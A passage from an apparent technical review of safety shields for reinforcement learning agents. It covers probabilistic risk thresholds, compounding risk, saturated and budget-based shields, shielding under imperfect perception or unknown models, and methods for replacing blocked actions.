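where δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest risk. At δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. The safest action always satisfies the condition, because multiplying its risk by a number no greater than 1 cannot make it larger. A relative threshold therefore always leaves the agent something to do.

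The price is that the permitted risk depends on how bad the situation already is. Here are three states with invented risks for three actions each:

| Risks of the three actions | Absolute threshold of 0.05 | Relative threshold with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.001 and 0.2 | Allows 0 and 0.001 | Allows only 0 |
| 0.02, 0.03 and 0.3 | Allows 0.02 and 0.03 | Allows 0.02 and 0.03 |
| 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 | Allows none, so falls back to 0.4 | Allows 0.4 and 0.7 |

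In the first state, the relative threshold blocks an action with a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm because a perfectly safe action exists. In the last state, it allows an action with a 70% chance of harm even though another action has a 40% chance. An absolute threshold with the safest action as its fallback seems the better default, because it sets the same risk limit in every state and the agent takes the least risky action when none meets that limit. Könighofer and colleagues also describe this combination.

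When comparing tools, it also helps to check how each one defines δ. Pranger and Könighofer use it for an absolute threshold, so raising it makes their shield more permissive, while raising δ in the formula above makes the shield stricter.

### What the threshold does to a learner

The review article compared thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 in the windy grid described earlier, with a 5% chance of displacement and a horizon of 20 steps. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations. The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0.

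The learned routes explain much of the difference. With a threshold of 0, the drone had to fly all the way round a building, which lowered its final reward. With 0.03 or 0.05, it could fly between the buildings, staying a little further from the walls than the unshielded drone did. These shields kept the shortcut but ruled out the riskiest routes, which left the agent less to search. The article plots violations during training, not the probability of a crash per flight, so a designer can't tell from the experiment how closely the threshold matches the risk of a whole delivery.

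In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer used much lower thresholds in experiments on MiniGridSafe, their collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving adversaries. In the "slippery cliff" world, an agent must reach a goal without sliding into lava. On a slippery tile, it slips with a probability of 0.1, either north or south depending on the tilt. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for touching lava. The shields had thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and no horizon, so each threshold applied to the probability of ever touching lava and in effect set how far from the lava the agent had to stay.

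Both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training, with only a few violations. Averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but slid into the lava throughout training. A designer who looked only at its reward could easily have missed this.

In the second MiniGridSafe world, the adversary grid described earlier, the threshold was 0.0 and the shielded agent still learned quickly. A zero threshold apparently does little harm where a risk-free route is also a good one, but in the windy grid it forced a long detour. Trying several thresholds is therefore worthwhile, and the software makes this easy because it computes and stores the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and applies the threshold afterwards.

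The review article also suggests changing the threshold during training, for example by relaxing it as the agent improves. The convergence argument would then no longer apply, because it requires a fixed shield.

### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent can choose at every step between a harmless action A and a useful action B that causes harm with probability 0.1. The designer wants the probability of harm over four steps to be at most 0.1, and sets the shield's threshold to 0.1. At the first step the shield allows B, because the agent could choose A from then on and keep the total at 0.1. If no harm occurs, the shield allows B at the second step for the same reason, and again at the third and fourth. An agent that always chooses B comes to harm with probability

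1 − 0.9² = 0.19 after two uses and 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34 after four.

The shield has followed its definition at every step, but the total risk is more than three times the limit. Longer missions widen the gap. A risk of 0.01 at each of 100 steps compounds to a total risk of about 63%.

The review article discusses an example of this kind, in which the limit is 0.1 over four steps and a policy meets it by using B at most once. Suppose the agent has passed the first step unharmed and now proposes B. The article considers three answers:

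- **Allow B.** The agent can still choose A for the rest of the run. This keeps the shield simple and close to the worst-case version. But the agent may use B at every step and break the limit.
- **Allow B only if the agent did not use it at the first step.** This keeps the total within the limit. But such shields are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they hold past risks against the agent even when nothing went wrong.
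- **Never allow B.** This works here because A is always available. In general, it can leave the agent with no allowed action even though safe policies exist.

The risk limit applies to all runs together, including those that ended in harm at the first step, so an agent is still restricted for a risk that it has survived. A policy that uses B twice harms someone in 19% of its runs.

The article uses the first answer, as does the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which leaves out past risk to keep the computation tractable. This is reasonable if the designer treats the threshold as a limit on each decision. A designer who needs a limit for the whole mission could divide that limit by the number of steps, but here that would give a threshold of 0.025 and rule out B, even though the mission limit permits using it once.

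### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A worst-case shield makes every agent safe and never interferes with an agent that was already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that a shield cannot, in general, do both when the risk limit is strictly between 0 and 1. Here, an agent is safe if the total probability of harm, from the start of the run, stays within the limit.

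The proof uses only five states. From the start state, the agent moves to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a harmless action, which ends the run safely, and a harmful one, which ends it in harm. The limit on the probability of harm is 0.5. An agent that takes the harmful action in only one room stays within the limit, because it reaches that room in half of its runs. An agent that takes the harmful action in both rooms exceeds the limit, because every run ends in harm.

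Now an agent in the left room proposes the harmful action. If the shield blocks the action, it may be interfering with an agent that would have behaved well in the right room and was within the limit. If the shield allows the action, it must block the harmful action in the right room, where it will interfere with an agent that does harm only there. Remembering the past doesn't help, because the agent enters only one room in each run and the correct decision depends on what it would have done in the other. The problem disappears with a limit of 0, because harm in either room exceeds the limit. The paper rescales the example to cover every other limit below 1.

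A designer therefore has to give something up, and the paper describes two simple ways to do so. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the paths the run did not take. It never interferes with an agent that meets the limit, but it lets through some agents that break it. In the two-room example, it allows the harmful action in both rooms. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about the paths not taken. It keeps every agent within the limit but blocks some that were already safe. In the example, it blocks the harmful action in both rooms.

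One of the paper's calculations shows how the two shields count risk toward the limit. A task has three steps. At each of the first two, the agent can take a 0.1 risk or avoid it, and the last step carries a 0.1 risk that it can't avoid. The total risk is at least 0.1 and at most 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and the limit is 0.2. The agent takes the risk at the first step with probability 0.5.

The optimistic shield starts from the minimum risk of 0.1, which is 0.1 below the limit of 0.2. If the agent were perfectly careful afterwards, the coin toss would raise the total to 0.145, so the shield allows it. The pessimistic shield starts from the maximum risk of 0.271, which must fall by 0.071 before the agent may act freely. The coin toss lowers it by only 0.0405, so the shield blocks it and makes the agent take the careful action. That lowers the maximum by 0.081 to 0.19, so the shield can allow any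 action at the second step.

A better compromise is a shield that keeps every agent within the limit but couldn't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. The paper calls such a shield *saturated*. In the two-room example, one saturated shield allows the harmful action only in the left room and another allows it only in the right. Neither is more correct, so the designer has to choose between them. The paper proves that saturated shields always exist but gives no algorithm that fully constructs one. Its practical method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's proposals from past runs. It allows each proposal if the worst agent that could then pass the shield would still be within the limit. The order of the log matters because early entries use up the permitted risk.

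Without a log, the shield can grow during use. It blocks a risky proposal the first time and, if the check succeeds, allows it from the next run onwards. Updating in the middle of a run would be a mistake. In the two-room example, every run would start from the same cautious shield and then add the harmful action in whichever room it entered, so harm would again be certain.

The paper compared these shields on four small models, with three agents and three limits for each, making 36 cases. One baseline was a version of the δ-shield that allows an action if its risk exceeds the lowest available by no more than a fixed amount. It exceeded the limit in 12 cases. For instance, a reward-seeking agent in a drone-delivery model had a 24% chance of harm without a shield. With the limit at 20%, this baseline allowed all of the agent's actions, so the risk stayed at 24%. The shield built from a log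 lowered the risk to exactly 20% and allowed 66% of the agent's actions, while the worst-case shield allowed 21%. The version of the δ-shield that multiplies by δ behaved identically to the worst-case shield in these models because their lowest achievable risk was 0.

These guarantees need much more data and memory than a simple threshold. In most cases the log-built shield came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps, and some shields needed over 400 megabytes. Speed was less of a problem, since the slowest shield answered about 700 queries per second. The method also assumes that the designer knows the model's probabilities. When these are estimated, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the total risk within a limit at a stated level of confidence.

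### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the two-room problem by asking more of the agent. They add a number to the state, the "safety level", which is the most risk that the agent may still take. It starts at the limit for the whole run. With each action, the agent must also announce a safety level for every state it might reach next. The shield checks two conditions:

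- The announced levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not average more than the current level.
- No announced level may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state.

In the two-room example, the agent starts with a level of 0.5. It could announce 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, which average 0.5. It may then do harm only in the left room. It could also announce the reverse, but it can't announce 1 for both. The shield now has information about what the agent may do in the room it doesn't enter, which the earlier shields lacked.

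Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy on these extended states keeps the total risk within the limit, both during and after training. They also show that the agent can still find a policy close to the best one the limit allows. An ordinary learning algorithm can train the agent, but the agent has to learn how to divide its risk budget as well as how to act. The designer needs to know the probabilities relevant to safety, as with the other shields here. *ProSh* (2025) also carries a risk budget in the state and does not require the designer to know these probabilities, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate.

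A budget of this kind seems the most natural way to limit risk over a whole mission when the designer controls the training. It doesn't suit a finished controller that outputs actions but no safety levels. A pessimistic shield, or one built from logs, would work better in that case.

### Computing the shield while the agent moves

In a large model, computing the risk of every action in every state can take too long. Pranger and Könighofer's tool has to list the states one by one, so it only works for small environments. Könighofer and colleagues instead analyse only the states that the agent could reach soon. They do this while the agent has nothing to decide, such as when a service robot is driving down a corridor and doesn't need to choose a direction until the end.

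The computation starts as soon as the robot enters the corridor:

1. The shield knows when the robot will reach the next junction, but not where the other moving agents will be by then. It works out their possible positions, using a model that gives a probability for each of their choices.
2. It follows all the agents from these positions for another h steps, which produces a small MDP of the near future.
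3. It computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision for each direction the robot could take at the junction.
4. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the directions that are too risky.

If another agent commits to a direction in the meantime, the shield can update the risks and reuse most of its earlier results. A direction whose risk was 0 needs no update, because it was safe whatever the other agents did.

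Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting the other snake off. Each snake chooses its direction at crossings, and the shield protects it from running into the other snake or itself. They measured 200 shield computations, with snakes of length 10 and 15 and horizons from 10 to 29 steps.

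| Horizon | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|
| Up to 17 steps | Under 1 second in every case |
| 20 steps | Under 1 second on average, about 3 seconds at worst |
| Close to 30 steps | Over 10 seconds on average, minutes at worst |

The time grew exponentially with the horizon but depended only slightly on the length of the snakes. A horizon of 15 was enough for a simple Q-learning snake to finish its training without losing a game to a collision.

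For comparison, Könighofer and colleagues cite an earlier shield, with a horizon of only 10 steps, that took about six hours to compute in advance on a standard laptop for a similar game on a map of comparable size. The comparison is rough because the games differed and the six hours covered every state, after which the shield only had to look up its answers. Computing the shield in advance may still be better for an environment small enough to analyse in an afternoon. But with a horizon near 30, each of the thousands of decision states in *Snake* would take over 10 seconds, and computing them all in advance would take days.

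The designer has to weigh computing time and safety when choosing the horizon. If the horizon is too short, the agent may reach a position where every direction is dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between any two neighbouring junctions, so that the shield's analysis extends at least to the next decision. The method suits environments with few decisions. If the agent has to decide at every step, there is almost no time to compute and the number of possible futures grows very quickly.

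The method has no upper limit on computing time, so the agent may reach a junction before the computation finishes. The agent must then be able to wait or do something else known to be safe. Könighofer and colleagues advise using the method only where this is possible, and preferably where the average time between decisions is longer than the average computing time. A service robot, for example, can stop at the end of its corridor until the result is ready. An aeroplane would need a holding manoeuvre checked in advance, or a shield computed before take-off, because it can't stop in flight.

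## Building a shield when the model is wrong or missing

Suppose builders put up a tower with a mirrored front in cell 3B, which the delivery drone's map still marks as free. A neural network labels the drone's camera images "free" or "building". The mirrored front reflects mostly cloud, so the network outputs "free". Given that output, the shield computes without error that flying north from 3A is safe, and the drone flies into the tower.

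The correctness proof for worst-case shields doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a conservative model and correct readings. Both assumptions fail here, since the map lacks the tower and the network misreads the picture. In the abstract of her lecture at ECOOP (2026), a programming conference, Könighofer treats an accurate world model as the central assumption of shielding.

A shield with a wrong model or wrong readings can let a dangerous action through (a *missed danger*), as with the tower, or block a safe one (a *false alarm*), for example because the network misclassifies a cloud as a building. A single false alarm usually only causes a detour, but constant false alarms leave the agent with few actions to choose from.

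### Measuring how often the camera is wrong

If the designer can measure the network's error rate, the shield can take it into account. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, do this for systems whose movements the designer can model exactly but whose perception relies on a neural network. They use a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state, not the state itself. Their method begins with an ordinary shield that assumes perfect perception, and adds three steps:

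1. Count, in a set of labelled pictures, how often the network gives each answer for each true state, and turn the counts into confidence intervals.
2. While the system runs, keep track of every *belief* (a probability for each possible true state) that fits the observations so far and some set of error rates within the intervals.
3. Allow an action only if, under every one of these beliefs, the ordinary shield would allow it with at least a chosen probability β.

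For an invented example, say that the network outputs "free" for 20 out of 1,000 labelled pictures of buildings. Its estimated miss rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Let the chance of a building ahead be 30% before the camera takes a picture, and let the network recognise free cells 95% of the time. If it outputs "free", the chance that a building is there anyway is

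0.3 × 0.02 / (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.009.

At the worst-case miss rate of 3.1%, the chance that the cell is occupied is 0.014. With β = 0.99, a shield that used only the 2% estimate would let the drone fly, because the cell would be free with probability 0.991. The interval shield blocks the action, because the worst-case probability is only 0.986.

The guarantee covers a finite number of steps and holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals. The designer chooses the confidence level of those intervals. Flying the drone past more buildings doesn't affect the guarantee, because the network still misreads the same share of them. Fog changes that share, and so does a street of mirrored towers if the labelled pictures showed mostly brick. The intervals allow for small changes in the error rates, but a miss rate of 20% would be far outside them.

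*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) has the perception component return a set of possible states, calibrated to contain the true state with a probability chosen by the user, so the designer doesn't have to model how a scene produces an image. But the guarantee is local and doesn't by itself limit the risk of a whole flight. Scarbro and Mangal point out that this kind of calibration can fail when a new policy changes how often the agent visits each state.

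A cruder shield records only which observations each state can produce, and ignores how often. That is sound, but if a building can ever look like free space, no single picture can rule out a building. Scarbro and Mangal found such a shield too conservative for some problems. They report that their own shields improved safety more than existing methods did in four simulated systems, including an aircraft that follows the centreline of a runway by camera. The version with the full guarantee was too slow for their largest models. A faster version samples beliefs instead of enclosing all of them, so it may overlook the worst one and doesn't have the same guarantee.

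### Noticing that the model is wrong

If the water tank's gauge shows a faster drop than the model allows, either the tank is leaking or the gauge is broken. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues then permits every action, so the designer has to decide separately what the system should do. A sensible procedure would be:

1. Switch to a fallback that doesn't rely on the part of the model that has failed. The drone could land. For the tank, neither valve setting is safe under both explanations, so the system should turn off the heater and call an operator.
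2. Extend the model to include what happened, and recompute the shield.
3. Let the agent continue only if the present state lies in the new winning region.

A single observation rarely shows that a probability in the model is wrong. If the model puts the chance of a gust at 5% per flight, 15 gusts in 100 flights would occur in fewer than one in 5,000 such series. A program that compares observed frequencies with the model could raise an alarm well before the 15th gust, but only after the drone has flown through some of them.

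Neither check would have prevented the drone from hitting the mirrored tower. As long as the network outputs "free", everything the shield receives is consistent with its model, so it gets no contradictory observation until the crash. A second sensor that works differently, such as radar, might have produced a reading that conflicted with the camera's in time.

### Allowing for a range of probabilities

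A designer who doesn't know how likely a gust is can estimate the probability from test flights, but a small sample may contain no gusts at all. If the true probability is 5% per flight, the chance of seeing no gust in 20 flights is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. A shield computed from that observed frequency would treat the wind as harmless.

A confidence interval avoids this mistake. If no gusts occur in 20 flights, the 95% interval for the probability of a gust runs from 0 to about 17%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* computes its shield from intervals like this one. The shield keeps the risk within the limit even under the probabilities in these intervals that make harm most likely. It uses a risk budget, as does the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

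The designer has to know the states and actions, and either the *graph* of the environment, which lists all possible transitions, or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. Without one of these, a rare gust can't be ruled out, however many times flying north has led to 4B. If the smallest probability is 0.01, about 370 flights north without a gust are enough to rule one out at 95% confidence.

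That figure is for a single action in a single cell. In a grid with 100 cells and four actions, the intervals for all 40,000 conceivable transitions have to be correct at the same time. Keeping the overall confidence at 95% would take over 1,400 flights for each action in each cell. If gusts occur with probability 0.001, below the minimum the designer assumed, the method may rule out a transition that does happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* also requires the list of possible transitions, which it calls a necessary assumption, but it doesn't require their probabilities.

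If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that follows the robust shield stays within the risk limit during and after training. Violations occur earlier, while the designer collects the data. The experiments used a simulator, where crashes do no damage, to draw between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state, including the disastrous ones. Collecting the same data with real drones would destroy many of them before the shield existed.

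The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with an overall confidence of 95%. Shields computed from intervals stayed within the risk limit, but shields computed from observed frequencies often exceeded it when the number of samples was small or moderate, even though their agents earned high rewards. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the reward came close to that of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

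Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. A single violation in 15 episodes shifts the result by almost 7 percentage points, so the main support for the guarantee is the proof.

Intervals also help with continuous systems whose equations of motion are unknown. In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) train a model that predicts the system's next state and how uncertain that prediction is. They turn this model into a finite MDP with probability intervals and use it to compute the largest set of safe policies. Their experiments include an autonomous spacecraft.

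In other cases, the designer knows the physics but not one of the quantities in it. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) has the designer prove safety once, with bounds on the unknown quantities left as parameters. A program then improves the bounds from observations while the system runs. Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at 10 metres per second and needs 10² / (2b) metres to stop, where b is its deceleration. If the designer knows only that b is at least 2 m/s², the shield has to brake 25 metres from the wall. Once measurements show that b is at least 4 m/s², the same safety rule lets the shield brake at 12.5 metres. The proof also rests on fixed assumptions, and better measurements won't make up for a wrong assumption.

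### Updating the shield while the agent learns

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* deals with a designer who has no simulator that can start in any state. The designer knows the graph of the environment but not the probabilities, and every episode begins in the same initial state. Violations may happen in the real world, so they count from the first episode. The algorithm collects its data while the agent trains:

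1. Compute a first shield without any data.
2. Let the agent train behind the shield for 1,000 episodes, and count every transition.
3. Estimate the probabilities again, compute a new shield, and return to step 2.

At first almost every action looks too risky, so the shield mostly uses its fallback, which allows any action whose estimated risk is within 0.01 of the lowest available.

This approach creates a conflict between safety and learning. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield assumes the risk is 30% and blocks the action. If the true risk is 12%, this false alarm may be permanent, because the agent can no longer gather the data that would narrow the interval. An *optimistic* shield assumes the risk is 10% and allows the action. If the true risk is 28%, the shield has missed a danger that later data will reveal, but some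 accidents will happen in the meantime.

By default, the algorithm uses a robust shield but lets the agent ignore it on one step in twenty, when the agent picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. In two of the five test environments, an agent that explored only within the shield settled on the first acceptable route and never found better ones. But nothing limits the risk on the random steps. The default estimator also doesn't guarantee that its intervals contain the true probabilities. Another estimator in the paper guarantees this with a confidence level that the designer chooses, but it needs more data and its estimates sometimes remained too imprecise.

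The experiments compared 21 configurations and repeated each one 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. In the "gravity" environment, the agent has to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. Without a shield, the agent's final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, despite a strong penalty. This fell to 4.5% with the true-probability shield and about 4% with the adaptive shield. However, the adaptive shield's caution reduced the agent's reward to about 8, compared with almost 20 under the true-probability shield.

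The horizon mattered a great deal in gravity:

| Horizon of the adaptive shield | Unsafe episodes under the final policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 steps | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 100 steps (default) | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 steps | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In another environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward, each 100 steps long. It took the risky road with horizons of up to 75 steps, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, but it switched to the safe road with horizons of 100 or more.

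The 5% limit didn't always hold. In an environment where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The other plane changes altitude at random, which takes a lot of data to learn, so the shield still relied mostly on its fallback. The robust shield's caution about unknown actions also backfired, because it kept the agent on its first route even though a safer one might have existed. The first route looked safe mainly because the agent had flown it often.

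Each new shield changes the task the agent is learning, so convergence results for fixed shields no longer apply. In three environments, rewards fell temporarily after some updates. The experiments tested update intervals from 250 to 2,000 episodes, and none was best in every environment. In "gravity", updating every 250 episodes removed all unsafe episodes from the final policy, but the average reward fell below zero. In "antlion", where an ant has to get past a predator, the same interval made the final policy less safe and less rewarding than updating every 1,500 episodes. A designer would have to tune the interval for each environment, and outside a simulator, every badly tuned attempt causes more violations.

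### Inferring the model from interaction alone

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) removed the need for a known graph in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*. The designer supplies the safety rule and a way to sort observations into finitely many categories. An algorithm then builds an automaton from what happens during training.

At first, the automaton is a tree with one state for every sequence of moves tried so far. The algorithm then merges states that behave alike. For instance, the drone may reach the same street corner by flying north and then east, or east and then north. If both histories have led to the same results over a long enough sequence of further moves, the algorithm merges their states. When the drone later crashes by flying east after one of them, the shield also blocks east after the other, even though the drone has never tried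 it there.

The original version of the algorithm merges states unless the data contradict the merge. Early in training there is too little data to rule out bad merges, so the algorithm combines states that differ, which causes false alarms. Waga and colleagues therefore merge states only if a long enough common sequence supports the merge. They also treat untried actions as safe, because a shield that blocked everything unknown would block almost everything at first. As a result, the agent has to cause most kinds of accident at least once before the shield can prevent them.

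Safety holds only in the limit, once the agent has tried everything the shield allows, in episodes long enough to reach every state. The method also assumes that the observed actions of the agent and the environment together determine the result of each move, so it doesn't cover disturbances the shield can't observe, such as an unmeasured gust of wind. Waga and colleagues removed all unobserved randomness from their test environments to meet this condition.

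The tests covered seven tasks, including the water tank, with 30 training runs for each task and method. On average, the shield led to fewer training episodes with violations than either unshielded learning or an earlier method for unknown environments. The size of the effect varied widely. In a car-racing game, violations fell by about 77% compared with unshielded learning. In a small grid with a second, randomly moving robot, they fell by only about 20%, from about 6,996 episodes to 5,623.

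The finished controllers were better in most tasks. In a taxi simulation, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57% without a shield to 100% with one. In the grid with the second robot, the share fell from 80% to 73%, and Waga and colleagues suspect that false alarms kept the agent from exploring useful routes. Inferring the automaton increased the running time by up to about two and a half hours.

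### Learning from catastrophes

The method in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) needs even less knowledge. It stores every catastrophic pair of state and action in a table and blocks it from then on, so an agent can make each mistake only once. Agents that share a table also avoid repeating each other's mistakes, which would suit a fleet of self-driving cars.

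The hard part is identifying which action was the mistake. In the water tank, an overflow may result from opening the valve three seconds earlier, in which case blocking the last action would not prevent it. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent is told which action was catastrophic. To identify that action, they suggest running a simulator backwards or having experts investigate, as they do after aviation accidents.

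They tested the table in a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. About 94% of episodes had no lava, but there were 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements of it. The agent couldn't see the lava and received only a label for the arrangement. All the very rare arrangements shared one label. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for touching lava.

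In results averaged over five runs, only the agent with the table reached the best policy. Every other method repeated a mistake within the first 200 episodes. A risk-averse method had the lowest mistake rates, but its agents learned to hardly move. When ten agents shared a table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables.

The guarantee does not cover first mistakes, and a world with many rare hazards has many of them. It also applies only when the agent meets exactly the same state again, which almost never happens when states are real numbers such as positions and speeds. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining the table with a learned classifier that can recognise similar mistakes. The table raises no false alarms if its entries are correct, but a classifier can raise them and can also miss dangers the agent has already met.

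### Choosing between false alarms and missed dangers

If an expert can label dangerous actions in advance, a classifier can learn from those labels instead of from accidents. In *Oracle-Guided Soft Shielding for Safe Move Prediction in Chess*, Rajendran, Arnez and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on labels from Stockfish, a strong chess program. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened Stockfish's evaluation of the position by more than 100 centipawns, or roughly one pawn. A second network proposed moves by imitating human games.

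In one version, the shield plays the most promising move whose predicted blunder probability is at most 0.3, or the most promising move overall if none qualifies. In another, it plays the least risky of the five most promising moves. In 100 games against Stockfish, 25.3% of moves in the second version were blunders, compared with 28.6% when the agent picked among the five without a shield. The improvement is larger than the reported margins of error. However, the shield has no formal guarantee, and with an error rate this high it would not be able to replace a model-based shield on a drone.

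The threshold affects which kind of mistake is more common. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 would block more real blunders and more good moves. The balance also depends on how rare dangerous proposals are. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones while wrongly blocking 1% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, it stops 99 dangerous actions and misses one, but it also blocks 999 safe ones, so only about 9% of its interventions are justified. That may be acceptable if a miss destroys a drone and a false alarm causes a delay of a few seconds, but a learner penalized for every intervention would mostly be punished for safe actions.

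Accidents reveal dangers the shield missed, but normal operation doesn't reveal when it blocked a safe action, because the action never takes place. To find these false alarms, an engineer has to log the blocked actions and test a sample of them where a mistake does no harm, such as in a simulator. The simulator needs to be more accurate than the model that produced the shield.

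## Choosing what replaces a blocked output

If the water tank's shield blocks "open", the only other output is "closed". Most components have more alternatives. If a car's shield blocks steering 24° to the right, the car can still steer at any smaller angle, so the designer has to decide which angle the shield sends to the wheels. This choice affects how well the system does its job. If the component is still learning, the choice also affects which actions it tries, and therefore what it can learn.

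### Before or after the component chooses

A pre-shield gives the component a list of safe actions to choose from, so the component needs an input for the list. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning have versions with such an input, but a pre-shield can be hard to add to an algorithm without one. The pre-shield of Alshiekh and colleagues also reads which action the agent picked, because rules like the three-second limit on the valve depend on past actions.

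A post-shield needs only the situation and the proposed action. It works with an already trained policy, and the component needs no information about the shield. It is the only option when the component outputs a single action and the designer can't change how that action is chosen, as with a human pilot or a controller bought as a compiled program. If a trained policy outputs probabilities for all actions, the designer can still remove the unsafe actions without changing the policy.

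*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests a post-shield on finished policies. In one simulation, four agents had to cross a map while keeping a minimum distance from each other. Their training had not taught them to keep this distance. Without the shield, the four policies tested succeeded in 53% to 66% of runs. With it, they succeeded in 93% to 97%, and the agents never came too close to each other.

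A post-shield that receives a single unsafe proposal has no information about the component's next choice. In the basic construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield then executes an arbitrary safe action, always the same one in a given situation. They suggest having the component send a ranked list of actions instead. If the drone proposes north, then west, then south, and only north is unsafe, the shield executes west. It picks an action outside the list only if every action on the list is unsafe.

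The agent's ranked list can be short. If it ranks every action by estimated value, the first safe entry is the action the agent would have chosen from a pre-shield's list of safe actions. Ranking therefore gives a post-shield much of the advantage of a pre-shield, provided the agent can score its options.

### Replacement, projection and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods by how they change the action. Let a be the proposed action in state s, and let φ(s, a) be 1 if the shield has verified the action as safe and 0 otherwise. For masking, let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy assigns to action a in state s.

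```
Replacement:  execute a       if φ(s, a) = 1
              execute ψ(s)    otherwise

Projection:   execute the action â closest to a for which φ(s, â) = 1

Masking:      π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) · π(a | s) / (sum of π(b | s) over all safe b)
```

In *replacement*, ψ(s) is either a safe action chosen uniformly at random or the output of a *failsafe controller*, a simple program that always has a safe action ready. Replacing a language model's blocked answer with a stock refusal works the same way. *Projection* requires a measure of distance between actions, which makes sense for angles but may not exist for a choice such as "open a door or call for help". *Masking* sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. Pre-shields use masking, while post-shields use replacement or projection.

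In an invented example, a car can steer from 30° left (−30°) to 30° right (+30°). A lorry is parked on the right, so only angles from −30° to +10° are safe. The component proposes +24°.

- **Replacement** with a random action may produce any angle from −30 to +10, including a sharp left turn. A failsafe controller might steer straight ahead, at 0.
- **Projection** gives +10, the nearest safe angle.
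- **Masking** has to work differently here, because the policy chooses from a continuous range instead of a list. Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the whole range into the safe one. Their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre, so it can use only the angles from −10 to +10. The proposal becomes (24 + 30) · 20/60 − 10 = +8.

Squeezing also changes commands that were already safe. A proposal of +6 becomes +2, so this kind of mask doesn't meet the requirement of minimal interference. It also prevents a sharp left turn, which would be safe. Dropping the common centre would allow that turn, but the mask would then change "straight ahead" to 10° left.

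The methods also differ in how much the shield has to compute. A failsafe controller supplies one action, and its work does not grow with the number of alternatives, whereas a mask over a list of actions has to check every entry. Krasowski and colleagues recommend masking when the component chooses from a list, where a mask is easy to build. They found replacement the easiest to implement for continuous actions. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable safety condition for it, partly because small numerical errors can leave the optimisation without a solution.

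### Which actions the learner gets to try

If the shield changes actions during training, the learner gathers experience from a different mix of actions than its policy proposes. For example, the steering policy might choose from five settings, with the shield again blocking the sharpest right turn because of the lorry. The table gives the probability that the car executes each setting.

| Setting | Proposed by the policy | Random replacement | Failsafe (straight ahead) | Projection | Masking |
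|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° left | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 10° left | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Straight | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10° right | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 20° right | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

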